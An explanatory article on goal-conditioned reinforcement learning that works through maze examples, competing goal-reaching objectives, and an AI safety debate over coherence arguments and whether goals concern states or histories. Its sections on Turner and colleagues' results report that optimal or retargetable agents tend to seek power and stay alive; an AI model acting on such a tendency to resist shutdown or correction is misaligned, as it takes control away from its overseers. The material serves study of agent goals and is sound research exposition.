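# Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning with targets given as states

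## What goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is, and why it matters what a goal is about

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which one agent learns to reach many different targets. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes a task in advance by writing a rule that assigns reward, and training produces a program that is good at that task. A goal-conditioned agent instead receives its task as an input at the start of each attempt, such as a position for a box, a point on a floor plan, or a photograph of how a table should look. If training has gone well, the same network behaves differently when given a different input. Typical applications are robot arms and navigation. The method also bears on a dispute in AI safety about what it means for a machine to have a goal, and about whether such a goal concerns the state of the world or the whole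 course of events that led to it.

### Reinforcement learning in a maze of eight squares

In a simple example, an agent moves around a grid three squares wide and three high, with columns A to C from left to right and rows 1 to 3 from bottom to top. A wall fills B1, the middle square of the bottom row, which leaves eight open squares. The agent starts at A1, in the bottom left corner, and its designer wants it at C1, in the bottom right.

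The *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, enough to predict what each action will do. In the maze, the state is the square the agent occupies. The agent's *actions* are to move north, south, east or west; a move into a wall or off the grid leaves it where it was. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for a given state and action. In the plain maze, the outcome of every move is certain, so these are all 0 or 1. On a slippery floor, a move might work four times in five and otherwise leave the agent where it was.

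After each action the agent gets a numerical *reward*. Here the move that enters C1 earns 1 and ends the episode (one attempt), and every other move earns 0. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how many moves came before it, and the *return* is the sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, the four-move route through A2, B2 and C2 has a return of 0.9³, about 0.73, because three moves come before the rewarded one. The six-move route along the top row has a return of 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Both routes earn the same reward, so the shorter one is better only because of the discount.

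A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions from states. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state for an agent that follows it. For the best policy in the maze, the values are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| **2** | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| **1** | 0.73 (start) | wall | goal |

The finer-grained *Q-function*, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. At A2, moving east is worth 0.81, bumping into the western edge 0.73 (it wastes a step), and moving north or south 0.66. An agent with these numbers needs no map, because it can pick the action with the highest one. It can also learn them from experience. Under the best policy, the Q-value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state, averaged over the states that might come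 next. This is the Bellman equation, and for the eastward move at A2 it gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, starts with arbitrary Q-values and after every move shifts one of them slightly toward the value computed from the equation.

So far the agent has known exactly where it is, but robots seldom do. An *observation* is what the sensors report at one moment, and it may leave out part of the state. Suppose the agent can sense only which of its four sides have walls. A1 and C1 both have walls to the west, south and east, so if the agent starts at A1 and its goal is to reach a place that feels like C1, it has already met the goal. A *history* is the whole sequence of states (or observations) and actions so far, so it contains more than a single state does. The four-move and six-move routes are different histories that end in the same state.

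### The commanded goal as a second input

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the destination can vary. At the start of each episode, a person or program gives the agent a *commanded goal*, g, and the policy chooses actions based on both the state and the goal. The Q-function also takes the goal as an argument, becoming Q(s, a, g). The walls and moves are the same as before, but the best move can change with the goal. If g is C1, the best move at A2 is still east. If g is A3, the best move at A2 is north, worth 1, and east is now a detour, though it is still worth 0.81.

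In a maze a goal can simply be a state, but a robot needs goals that specify less than the full state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives definitions for this case that papers from 2026 still use in substance. In one of its tasks, a robot arm pushes a box across a table. The full state includes the angle and velocity of every joint in the arm and the position, rotation and velocity of the box. The goal is only the desired position of the box, given as three numbers, and the *goal space* is the set of all such positions. Each goal g has a *goal predicate*, f_g(s), a yes-or-no test on a state that equals 1 when the box lies within a fixed tolerance of g and 0 otherwise. The *achieved-goal mapping*, m(s), takes a state to a goal which that state satisfies. In this task, m(s) is the box's current position. The only formal requirement is that every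 state passes the test for its own achieved goal, so if g = m(s), then f_g(s) = 1.

Because the goal concerns only the box's position, many states satisfy the same goal. The arm may be folded or stretched out. The box may even be moving, since velocity is part of the state but not of the goal, so a box that slides through the target satisfies the goal for the instant it is there. The reward is −1 for every step after which the goal is not satisfied and 0 for every step after which it is. The predicate that tests the goal takes the full state as input, but the policy in these experiments receives only the position of the gripper, the relative positions of the box and target, and the gap between the fingers. Velocities are left out to make it easier to move the policy to a physical robot.

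*ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, uses the same reward with the same kind of tolerance. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the mapping a projection, which extracts the robot's position in navigation tasks and the object's position in manipulation. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes three uses of the word "goal". The desired goal is the target the task sets, the achieved goal is the one the current state satisfies, and the behavioural goal is the one used in a particular episode. The behavioural goal can differ from the desired one when a training method substitutes another. Hindsight experience replay does this by training on past episodes as if the state reached had been the commanded goal.

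The predicate f_g takes a single state as input. "Box at g" is therefore a *state-domain goal*, because whether the agent has met it depends only on the current state, not on how or when the agent got there. "Box at g, without its ever having left the table" and "box at g on the tenth step" are *history-domain goals*, because the box's position at one moment isn't enough to check either of them. The distinction depends on what the designer includes in the state. Adding a clock and a flag that records whether the box has ever left the table would turn both history-domain goals into tests on a single state. Adding a complete log of events would do the same for every history-domain goal, so the distinction is meaningful only if the description of the state is fixed beforehand and kept small.

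### From one table to one network

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, argued for a separate algorithm for goals that change over time, because Q-learning can handle them but doesn't exploit their special structure. Her alternative, DG-learning (for "distance to goal"), uses no reward function. It estimates DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent begins with action a, and picks the action with the lowest estimate. In the plain maze, the distance from A1 to C1, starting north, is 4. On the slippery floor, where each step takes 1.25 tries on average, it is 5.

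The commanded goal influences what the agent does but not how the world responds. A move from A2 to B2 is as much evidence about the distance to A3 or B3 as about the distance to C1, so the algorithm can update its estimates for every goal after every move. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling reported that DG-learning with this all-goals updating learned to reach changing goals with an order of magnitude less data than conventional Q-learning. The drawback is that the table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, which comes to 256 entries for the eight-square maze and grows with the square of the number of states. Her remedy was to have the agent aim for landmarks on the way to distant goals, which made learning faster at first but the final paths somewhat worse.

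*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) applied the idea of learning about many things at once to a physical robot. Many small learners, called demons, run in parallel on one stream of sensor data. Each demon has its own value function, with its own reward and its own rule for when to stop adding up reward. Some demons only predict, for instance whether the robot will soon hit something. Control demons also use their value functions to improve a policy, and so learn how to achieve a goal. The robot can follow only one policy at a time, so the demons have to learn *off-policy*, from actions chosen for some other purpose.

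In Horde, each new goal required a new demon with its own set of weights to learn. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to replace the collection of demons with a single network that takes both the state and the goal as inputs.

### What a utility function ranges over

A well-known argument in AI safety runs as follows. Whatever an agent wants, it does best by assigning consistent numerical values to outcomes and maximising the expected total. A highly capable agent will therefore be a maximiser of expected utility, and a very competent maximiser is dangerous if its goals differ from ours. The opening step rests on *coherence arguments*, of which AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives a standard example. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples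 will pay a little for each swap, and will end up with the original fruit and less money. (Even this step has its critics: *There are no coherence theorems* points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the usual citation here, makes no reference to exploitation.)

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility. Katja Grace's reply, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), illustrates his point with a creature that twitches on the ground. A utility function can assign 1 whenever the creature does exactly what it actually does, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. The creature maximises that function perfectly. The same construction works for any behaviour, so saying that something maximises utility doesn't rule out any behaviour. Circular trades need not be mistakes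 either. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home has lost nothing if they wanted a trip to Paris. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo judged Shah broadly correct but thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it.

The trick works only if utility can depend on histories. Imagine an agent that walks round the loop A2, A3, B3, B2 for ever. A utility function over histories can make this optimal by rewarding A2 on steps 1, 5 and 9, A3 on steps 2, 6 and 10, and so on. Suppose instead that utility is a fixed score for each square, collected at every step. If one of the four squares scores higher than the others, the agent would do better to stay there, which it can always do because every square in this maze has a wall or an edge to bump into. Observing the agent walk the loop can therefore refute the claim that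 it is maximising utility, unless it scores all four squares equally.

Claims about what *most* goals imply need a narrower domain for the same reason. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved one such claim for Markov decision processes, the formal name for environments like the maze. They showed that certain symmetries in the environment are enough for optimal policies to tend to seek power. As Turner and Tadepalli later summarized it, most reward functions in fully observable environments have an optimal policy that keeps options open and stays alive.

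Whether most utility functions favour keeping options open depends on what utility is defined over. Suppose the agent is at A2 with three moves left, and its utility depends only on the square where it ends up. After a move east it can still finish on any of the eight squares, but after a move south it can finish on only four. East is therefore never a mistake, while south allows the best outcome under only half of the possible rankings of the squares. If utility instead depends on the whole history, including actions, the tendency to keep options open disappears. Each opening move leaves 16 possible continuations, so every utility function that favours east has a twin, with the values swapped, that favours south.

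Grace accepts the logic of Shah's argument but thinks it leaves the practical question open. Coherence may make some behaviours likelier than others even if it rules none out. An outsider can always invent a utility function that makes the twitching look coherent, but if the creature's actual preferences conflict, it has a reason to change. She compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and one stuck because the partners disagree about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look alike from outside, but only the second is likely to drive off. She guesses that creatures which resolve such conflicts mostly become less wasteful versions of what they were, and so more goal-directed, and rarely become devoted to one particular series of twitches. She does not conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong this pressure is.

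In the comments under Grace's essay on the forum LessWrong, she and Shah disagreed about little. Grace separated having goals weakly (some drive toward something, at least sometimes) from having them strongly (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). Shah agreed that coherence could push an agent from weak goals to strong ones. But he denied that coherence arguments show that an intelligent system has goals even weakly, and he questioned whether GPT-3, a language model of the time, cared about anything. Ngo objected that Grace's reply relies on inner preferences, which he argued nobody can yet define for a real system without falling back on its behaviour, and that brings back the problem of the twitching creature. He compared expected utility to the health points of a character in a game, a concept that supports tidy theorems but is little help in designing an artificial liver.

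A trained system with a state-domain goal would give this dispute a concrete case. Shah wants a reason to assume that an agent's preferences concern states, and a goal-conditioned agent provides one, because engineers wrote a predicate on states and training rewarded the network for satisfying it. The twitching creature's utility function predicts nothing, because an observer has to construct it from twitches that have already happened. A commanded goal is set before the agent acts, so an experimenter can change g, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent heads for the new target from starting points it has never encountered. If it does, the hypothesis that it acts to bring about states that satisfy f_g has passed a test it could have failed. This also partly answers Ngo's objection, because an experiment on an input does not require a prior theory of inner preferences.

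A network may respond to the target state g and still pursue something else that merely coincided with g during training. Even an agent that clearly pursued g would show only that people can build agents with goals about states, which Shah never disputed. It would leave open whether intelligence tends to produce such goals.

This raises three questions about goal-conditioned agents. The first is whether they are the clearest real case of goals that concern states rather than histories. Mathematical analysis can establish how the training objective ranks outcomes, including whether discounts and time limits make the ranking depend on timing, and tests on trained networks can check whether the network pursues the commanded goal or a stand-in for it. The second is how far people can redirect such agents in practice. There are theorems about *retargetable* decision procedures, whose choices move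 from one set of outcomes to another when a parameter changes, but only experiments in simulation and on robots can measure how readily a trained agent follows a new command. The third is how well the agents reach goals they never trained on. The evidence comes from simulations, from benchmarks that leave some goals or start-goal pairs out of training, and from robots, which have to use camera images and position estimates instead of the full state.

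## Mathematical analysis of what the goal-reaching objective ranks

The goal predicate f_g gives a yes or no for a single state, but to compare policies, including those that succeed only some of the time, a learning algorithm needs a number for a whole attempt. The designer therefore has to turn "reach g" into a quantity to maximise. This can be done in more than one way, and the usual choices depend on when the agent arrives or how long it stays, as well as on where it ends up. That puts in doubt whether a goal-conditioned agent has a state-domain goal.

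### Three objectives for the same goal

*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three objectives that together cover much of the literature. To keep the mathematics simple, it takes each goal to be a single state, g. Below, S_t is the state after t steps, P is a probability under the agent's policy, and K is a fixed number of steps.

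The *persistent* objective gives a reward of 1 − γ for every step at the goal, and discounts later rewards:

J_persistent = (1 − γ) × [P(S₁ = g) + γ P(S₂ = g) + γ² P(S₃ = g) + …]

The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The *exact-timing* objective gives a reward of 1 for being at the goal at step K and ignores every other step:

J_exact = P(S_K = g)

The *opportunity-window* objective rewards the first arrival, as long as it comes within K steps. If T is the step at which the agent first reaches g, then

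J_window = the expected value of γ^(T−1), counting 0 if T is greater than K

In the eight-square maze with γ = 0.9, an agent that takes the four-move route from A1 to C1 and then stays there by bumping into the edge scores 0.9³, or 0.73, on both the persistent objective and a ten-step window. The six-move route scores 0.59 on both. Under exact timing with K = 6, both routes score 1, because an agent that arrives early can wait. With K = 4 the six-move route scores 0, and with K = 3 every route scores 0.

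All three objectives are in use. *ViSA* (2026) and *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) reward the agent in proportion to the probability that its next state is g, which is the persistent form. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) counts success only if the agent is at the goal when the episode ends, and its policy takes the number of remaining steps as an extra input. In *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin et al., 2026), a method for exploring unfamiliar environments, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The value of a state is then the expected discount at first arrival, which is the window objective with no time limit, apart from one factor of γ.

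The choice also affects which training methods are sound. Suppose an agent wanders around the maze and happens to be at C1 after ten moves. Its record is a flawless demonstration of how to be at C1 after exactly ten moves, but a poor one of how to get there fast. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* trains on such records, substituting the final state for the original goal, and notes that this produces optimal examples for the probability of success but not for speed. Modirshanechi and colleagues likewise match exact timing to the simplest version of hindsight experience replay, which substitutes the final state. They warn that training on one objective and testing on another may greatly reduce performance, though their argument is mathematical and they do not measure the loss.

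### A jump and a bridge

The objectives can rank policies differently when the agent has to choose between a fast route and a reliable one. Suppose the agent is on one bank of a river and g is on the other. It can jump, which reaches g in one step with probability 0.5 and otherwise drops it into a pit it can't leave. Or it can take a bridge, which always reaches g in three steps.

Under the window objective with a three-step limit, the jump scores 0.5 at any discount, because any reward comes at the first step. The bridge scores γ², so it ranks higher than the jump only when γ is above about 0.71. For example, the bridge scores 0.81 at γ = 0.9 but 0.36 at γ = 0.6. With a two-step limit, the bridge scores 0, so the jump ranks higher at every discount.

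The ranking of states is the same throughout. State g satisfies the predicate, and the near bank, the bridge and the pit all fail it equally. The discount and the time limit determine how much delay a gain in reliability is worth, which "reach g" leaves unspecified.

For any two given policies, a discount factor close enough to 1 ranks the more reliable one first. But with γ = 0.9 the jump scores higher than any bridge of eight steps or more, and with γ = 0.99 it scores higher than any bridge of seventy or more. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, proved for discounted costs that whatever discount factor the designer fixes in advance, there is some environment in which the policy less likely to reach the goal gets the better score.

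Researchers in automated planning had already met this problem in terms of costs. If each step costs 1, the bridge costs 3, but the expected cost of reaching g by jumping is infinite, because half of the attempts never get there. When every available policy risks a dead end, every expected cost is infinite, so the criterion can't rank the policies. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) offers two replacements. One sets a finite penalty, D, for failure and lets the agent give up and accept it. In the river example, the jump then costs 1 + D/2 on average. Giving up at once has the lowest expected cost if D is below 2, jumping if D is between 2 and 4, and the bridge if D is above 4. In the paper's own example, a traveller going to a concert in another city can sensibly take a cheap flight with a risky connection, because missing the concert wastes only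 the price of the ticket.

The second replacement is for cases like climbing Everest, where failure can mean death. It maximises the probability of success first and uses cost only to break ties, so it always selects the bridge. Freire and Delgado think this is too rigid, because it would choose a policy that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1,000 over one that succeeds 89% of the time at a cost of 1. They propose adding a fixed bonus for reaching the goal to a bounded utility for cost. If the bonus is large enough, any attempt that succeeds ranks above any that fails, but a policy with a slightly higher risk of failure can still be preferred if its cost is much lower.

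To prove that all three of their objectives can disagree in a single environment, Modirshanechi and colleagues use a river with one more option. The agent starts at s₁ and can walk through s₂ and s₃ to g in three steps. It can also jump from s₁, with success probability ε₁, or from s₂, with a higher success probability ε₂. A failed jump ends in a trap. With K = 2, the three objectives require three different plans whenever γ is larger than both √ε₁ and ε₂ but smaller than ε₁/ε₂. The values ε₁ = 0.4, ε₂ = 0.5 and γ = 0.7 meet this condition, and give the following scores if the agent stays at g once it arrives:

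| Plan | Persistent | Exact timing, K = 2 | Window, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk all the way | **0.49** | 0 | 0 |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.35 | **0.50** | 0.35 |
| Jump at once | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |

The persistent objective has no deadline, so the safe walk is best. The exact-timing objective gives no credit for arriving before the second step, so the agent should use its spare step to reach the better place to jump from. Under the window objective, taking the spare step multiplies the value by 0.7, a loss larger than the gain from the better jump. The result shows that such environments exist, but not how common they are.

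### When the objectives agree

If the agent has only one step, the three objectives are the same. Modirshanechi and colleagues also prove three broader results, each of which removes part of the conflict.

In a deterministic environment, no route is more reliable than another, so the shortest path is optimal under both the persistent and the window objective, for any time limit and any discount strictly between 0 and 1. The plain maze is deterministic and, according to the paper, so are some standard benchmarks.

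Random environments need a different argument. Suppose the window has no time limit and the policy is *stationary*, meaning that it applies the same rule at every step. The persistent score from a state s is then a simple function of two window scores:

J_persistent(s, g) = (1 − γ) J_window(s, g) / (1 − γ J_window(g, g))

J_window(s, g) measures how quickly and reliably the agent reaches g from s. J_window(g, g) measures the same for returning to g after a step that starts there, and it equals 1 if the agent can stay at g. Raising either term raises the persistent score, and the best stationary policy maximises both, so the two objectives have the same optimal stationary policies. An agent trained to spend time at g can therefore be used to reach g quickly.

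If the agent can always stay where it is and there is no discount, a K-step window and exact timing at K have the same best score. An agent that is at g at step K has arrived within K steps, and an agent that arrives early can wait there until step K. This can fail if the agent cannot wait. If every move in the maze had to end on a different square, an agent starting at A1 could never be at C1 after exactly five moves, because each move would switch it between two sets of squares, and A1 and C1 belong to the same set.

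These results assume that a goal is a single state. A box's position is not a single state, because the box could have different velocities there. Suppose the environment is deterministic and has no time limit. A hard push sends the box through the target position on the first step and then off the table for good, while a gentle push brings it there on the third step and leaves it there. With γ = 0.9, the window objective ranks the hard push higher (1 versus 0.81), while the persistent objective ranks the gentle push higher (0.81 versus 0.1). Modirshanechi and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations, and give a location without a velocity as an example of a goal that violates it.

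*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that every state that satisfies the goal is *absorbing*, meaning that the agent remains there whatever it does. An agent that reaches the goal therefore stays there, so the persistent and unlimited-window scores are equal. The assumption simplifies the proofs, but it doesn't hold when, for example, a box slides past its target.

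### Whether the goal is still about states

The argument for calling these goals state-domain starts with the reward, which Lei and colleagues define as 1 if the achieved-goal mapping takes the current state to g and 0 otherwise. This reward is *Markov*, meaning that for a given goal it depends only on the current state, not on the time or past actions. Under the persistent objective, and under the window objective with no time limit, the best action also depends only on the current state and the commanded goal, so the agent doesn't need to remember earlier parts of the episode.

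Discounting need not count as a preference about time either. Suppose an agent cares only about whether it ever reaches g, but there is a 40% chance after each step that the attempt is cut off. The bridge succeeds only if the attempt survives two of these chances, which has probability 0.6², or 0.36, the same as its score under a discount of 0.6. The jump still succeeds with probability 0.5. The discounted agent and the agent with an uncertain lifespan therefore make the same choices. Modirshanechi and colleagues similarly prove that the persistent objective is equivalent to exact timing if K is random, the agent doesn't know its value, and the chance that K is the next step is always 1 − γ. However, the uncertain lifespan is usually fictional, which weakens this defence. An engineer who sets γ to 0.99 for a robot arm does not expect a 1% chance at every step that the attempt will stop.

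The argument against treating these objectives as rankings of states is that a sum of rewards for states still scores a trajectory. "At g after one step" and "at g after three steps" end in the same state, but the window objective with γ = 0.9 gives them scores of 1 and 0.81. The persistent objective also gives different scores to an agent that stays at g and one that passes through it. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, note that in planning, the "outcome" an agent has preferences about could be the state a plan produces or the entire history of states over the agent's lifetime. In these terms, the discounted objectives rank histories.

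Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, proved a condition for maximising expected utility to amount to maximising the probability that the goal holds at the end of a plan. They allowed utility to depend on a *chronicle*, a complete specification of the world over time. For the two objectives always to agree, utility must have one high value for every chronicle that ends with the goal satisfied and one low value for every other chronicle. Exact timing meets this condition if the plan ends at step K. The discounted window doesn't, because its utility is different for each arrival time. Even an undiscounted window fails to meet it when the agent can reach g and then leave, because the final state doesn't determine whether the agent was ever at g.

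Still, these objectives use very little of the history. An agent with three moves in the maze has 64 possible sequences of actions. Exact timing sorts them into at most two classes, a three-step window into at most four, and three steps of persistent reward into at most eight. None of them takes account of the route or the actions themselves. A schedule of arrival times therefore cannot single out one history, down to each twitch, as the utility function that makes Shah's twitching creature look rational must do.

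Discounting makes the objective depend on the history, but it can also make a hypothesis about the agent's goal easier to test. Suppose an observer watches an agent walk round the upper loop of the maze for ninety moves. If the objective is to be at C1 at step 100, or to arrive by then with no discount, this behaviour is consistent with it, because the agent still has enough time to reach C1. With a discount, each lap lowers the return the agent can get, so the behaviour counts against the claim that it is maximising its chance of reaching C1.

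The two cases are about different things, the target state and the success metric. A *target state* is a condition that the agent's actions are meant to bring about, and a *success metric* is the quantity that ranks one attempt above another. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the target is the set of states that satisfy f_g, and the metric is one of the three objectives with its particular γ and K. The target is state-domain, but the metric is state-domain only for exact timing with a fixed K.

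Some older formalisms specify the target and the metric separately. In *Utility-Directed Planning*, a goal consists of a logical formula, a function for how the value of satisfying the formula decays after a deadline, and a number for how much the goal is worth. The formula gives the target, and the other two belong to the metric. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (2024) separates them differently. It starts with a policy whose probability of failing to reach the target is below a fixed bound, then tries to increase reward while preserving that bound.

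We can't predict from an agent's target g alone whether it will cross the bridge or take an even chance of falling into the pit. We also need to know its discount. Falling into the pit would also stop the agent from carrying out any later command, but the objective for g gives that no weight. So changing the commanded goal changes where the agent tries to go, but not its willingness to gamble, which was set in training.

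### Adding a clock or a flag to the state

A designer can try to restore a pure state-domain goal by adding the missing information to the state. If the agent must be at g at an exact time, the state needs a clock. If the agent must reach g within a time window, the state needs a clock and a flag that records whether the agent has already reached g, though the flag is unnecessary if the episode ends on arrival. With no time limit and no discount, the flag alone is enough.

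The first drawback is that the state space grows. The eight-square maze with a ten-step limit has 11 possible clock readings and two flag settings, so 8 states become 176, and a table of Q-values for every state, action and commanded square grows from 256 entries to 5,632. Under Freire and Delgado's proposal, the best action depends on the cost the agent has already accumulated, so they also have to enlarge the state, by adding that cost to it. Their test river is a grid of 5 by 100 squares and they track costs up to 1,000, so 500 positions become about half a million states. A neural network needn't store a separate number for each state, but it still has to learn how the best action changes with the clock. For example, in the three-step version of the river used for the proof, jumping from s₂ is right under exact timing if one step remains and wrong if two or more do.

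With a discount, the repair also fails. Once the clock is part of the state, "at g at step 1" and "at g at step 3" are different states. Both count as being at g, but the discounted window scores them differently. A yes-or-no predicate can't represent that difference, so the designer has to replace it with a graded score for states. The agent then has a utility function over enlarged states rather than a goal in the simple sense of a condition that a state either meets or doesn't.

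The other drawback is conceptual, because the distinction between state-domain and history-domain goals depends on a small, fixed description of the state. *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024) defines states without one. It defines a goal as a preference between probability distributions over sequences of observations and actions, and a state as a class of distributions that are equally good for that goal. Under the window objective with γ = 0.9, arriving for certain at the third step is exactly as good as an 81% chance of arriving at the first step with no chance afterwards, so the two belong to the same state, although they have little in common as descriptions of the world. This definition suits the paper's purpose of explaining how animals and people might form concepts that serve their needs. But it makes every goal a goal about states, so it can't be used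 to distinguish state-domain goals from the rest.

A short clock is a much milder change than that, and it is reasonable where the task has a deadline. Only a clock that the designer adds afterwards, to make the objective fit the description, weakens the claim to have found a goal about states. Some goal-conditioned agents fall outside the category for a simpler reason, which is that their goals can include actions. Yang and colleagues allow a goal to include an action as well as a state, since in some environments an action such as "pick" ends the episode. Whether the agent has met such a goal depends on what it did, even though no timing is involved.

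### Planners, thermostats and chess programs

If goal-conditioned agents are only a partial example of state-domain goals, a better example might be a planner, a controller that holds a quantity at a set value, or a program that plays a game for the sake of the final result. The sources on planning compare goals with utilities in detail, but the comparison with trained agents that follows is an argument from the definitions, not a position that a particular author defends.

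A *classical planner* takes a description of the initial state, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a formula that describes the goal. It searches for a sequence of actions that makes the formula true in the last state. Haddawy and Hanks write that any plan that moves the world into one of the goal states is "equally good". They surveyed the AI Planning Systems conferences of 1992, 1994 and 1996 and found 67 papers that presented planning algorithms and defined success clearly enough to classify. Of these, 55 defined success this way. Both the target and the metric concern the final state, and there is no discount, so the classical planner fits the definition of a state-domain goal better than the goal-conditioned agent does.

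This simplicity has a drawback, which Wellman and Doyle illustrate with the hungry monkey of planning textbooks, whose goal is to have bananas. Plans that satisfy the goal can differ in how long they take, how good the bananas are, and whether the monkey slips on a peel. The goal gives no reason to prefer one of these plans to another, and no guidance at all if the monkey can't be sure of getting any bananas. Planners therefore usually add another criterion. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (2014) gives the standard definition, on which a plan succeeds if the goal holds in the last state, but also assigns each plan a cost, which in the basic case is its number of actions. A planner that minimizes this cost is ranking trajectories, just as a discounted agent is. Goals can also concern more than the last state. *Initial States and Goals*, in the textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations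 of Computational Agents, distinguishes achievement goals, which must hold in the final state, from maintenance goals, which must hold in every state on the way, and transient goals, which must hold at some point but not necessarily at the end.

A thermostat is a *set-point controller*. It has a target, such as 20 degrees, that can be changed by turning a dial. There is no final state, because the controller must hold the room at the target indefinitely. Of the three objectives, the persistent one is closest to this. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that as γ approaches 1, the persistent score of a stationary policy approaches the long-run share of time that the agent spends at g. In this limit, a delay before arrival no longer matters. The bridge scores 1 and the jump 0.5, and the bridge would still score 1 if it were a thousand steps long. The score still depends on how long the agent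 stays at g, so even this objective depends on more than a single state.

A simple controller cannot take a detour. Suppose a controller in the maze always moves to reduce its straight-line distance to C1. From A1, it keeps pushing east into the wall at B1. A goal-conditioned agent that has learned the maze moves north first, off the straight line, because its values account for what it can reach later. The difference is smaller for more elaborate controllers that plan ahead with a model of the system. But the thermostat fits Grace's description of having a goal weakly, as something with a drive toward an outcome and little flexibility in how to get there.

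A chess program that is rewarded only at the end of the game has a metric much like the planner's. Without discounting, a win in thirty moves is worth the same as a win in ninety. Wellman and Doyle mention chess as a case where two values seem enough to describe the final outcome. They say that the positions in between should be judged by the probability of achieving the goal, an idea they credit to a 1962 paper by Good. They add that even in chess, using two values is an approximation, because it leaves out draws and the importance of one game within a match.

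The chess program also shows that a state can need a clock and a flag outside philosophers' examples. A full chess state must include a small amount of history as well as the arrangement of pieces, because a player may castle only if the king and rook have not moved, and the rules on draws depend on repeated positions and on how many moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move. The more serious drawback for this comparison is that the goal is fixed. Nobody can tell an ordinary chess program to aim for a particular arrangement of pieces instead of a win, so an experimenter can't change the target and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

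The planner can be given that test, and it will pass. A sound planner that receives a new formula returns a plan for that formula, because its programmers wrote a search procedure that checks every candidate plan against the input. Since the programmers built in this connection between formula and behaviour, the planner contributes little to the dispute over whether trained systems have goals about states. A goal-conditioned network learns the connection in training, and the connection can be weak or hold only for the targets that training covered. Modirshanechi and colleagues define *goal sensitivity* to measure its strength. It compares how well an agent does at a goal when commanded to pursue it with how well the agent does at that same goal when given a random command.

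## Mathematical analysis of agents whose target can be swapped

A new command changes only part of what a goal-conditioned agent does. Two lines of theory deal with this. Research on power-seeking in AI safety studies the choices that a decision procedure makes under most settings of its target. Research on goal-conditioned learning measures how closely a particular agent's results follow its commands.

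### Counting the settings that lead to each outcome

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, introduce their result with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player runs through a maze eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. In their simplified version the game can end in three ways. If Pac-Man turns left, he runs into a ghost and dies. If he turns right, he can finish at a cherry or at an apple. The agent has a utility for each ending and chooses the highest. Suppose the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0. There are six ways to assign them:

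| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Being killed by the ghost is the best ending in two of the six rows. In either of those rows, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives a row in which a fruit is best. The four possible swaps give four different rows.

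The general definition allows any parameter θ that sets the procedure's target, and any two sets of outcomes, A and B. Write f(A | θ) for the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in A when its setting is θ. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if some fixed permutation φ, a way of shuffling the entries of θ, reverses every preference for A:

if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ)

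It is n-fold retargetable if n different permutations do this, the procedure accepts all the shuffled settings, and no two of the permutations ever lead to the same setting. The *orbit* of θ is the set of all its shuffled versions, like the six rows of the table. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1, where n is 2 in Pac-Man. The proof generalises the swaps in the table. Each setting that favours A leads to n settings that favour B, and none of these is counted twice.

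An agent can meet the definition without choosing well. One that picks an ending at random meets it trivially, because it gets a fruit two times in three whatever its utilities are. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and dies only on a 1 also meets it. A procedure that always runs into the ghost does not, because changing its setting never changes the outcome.

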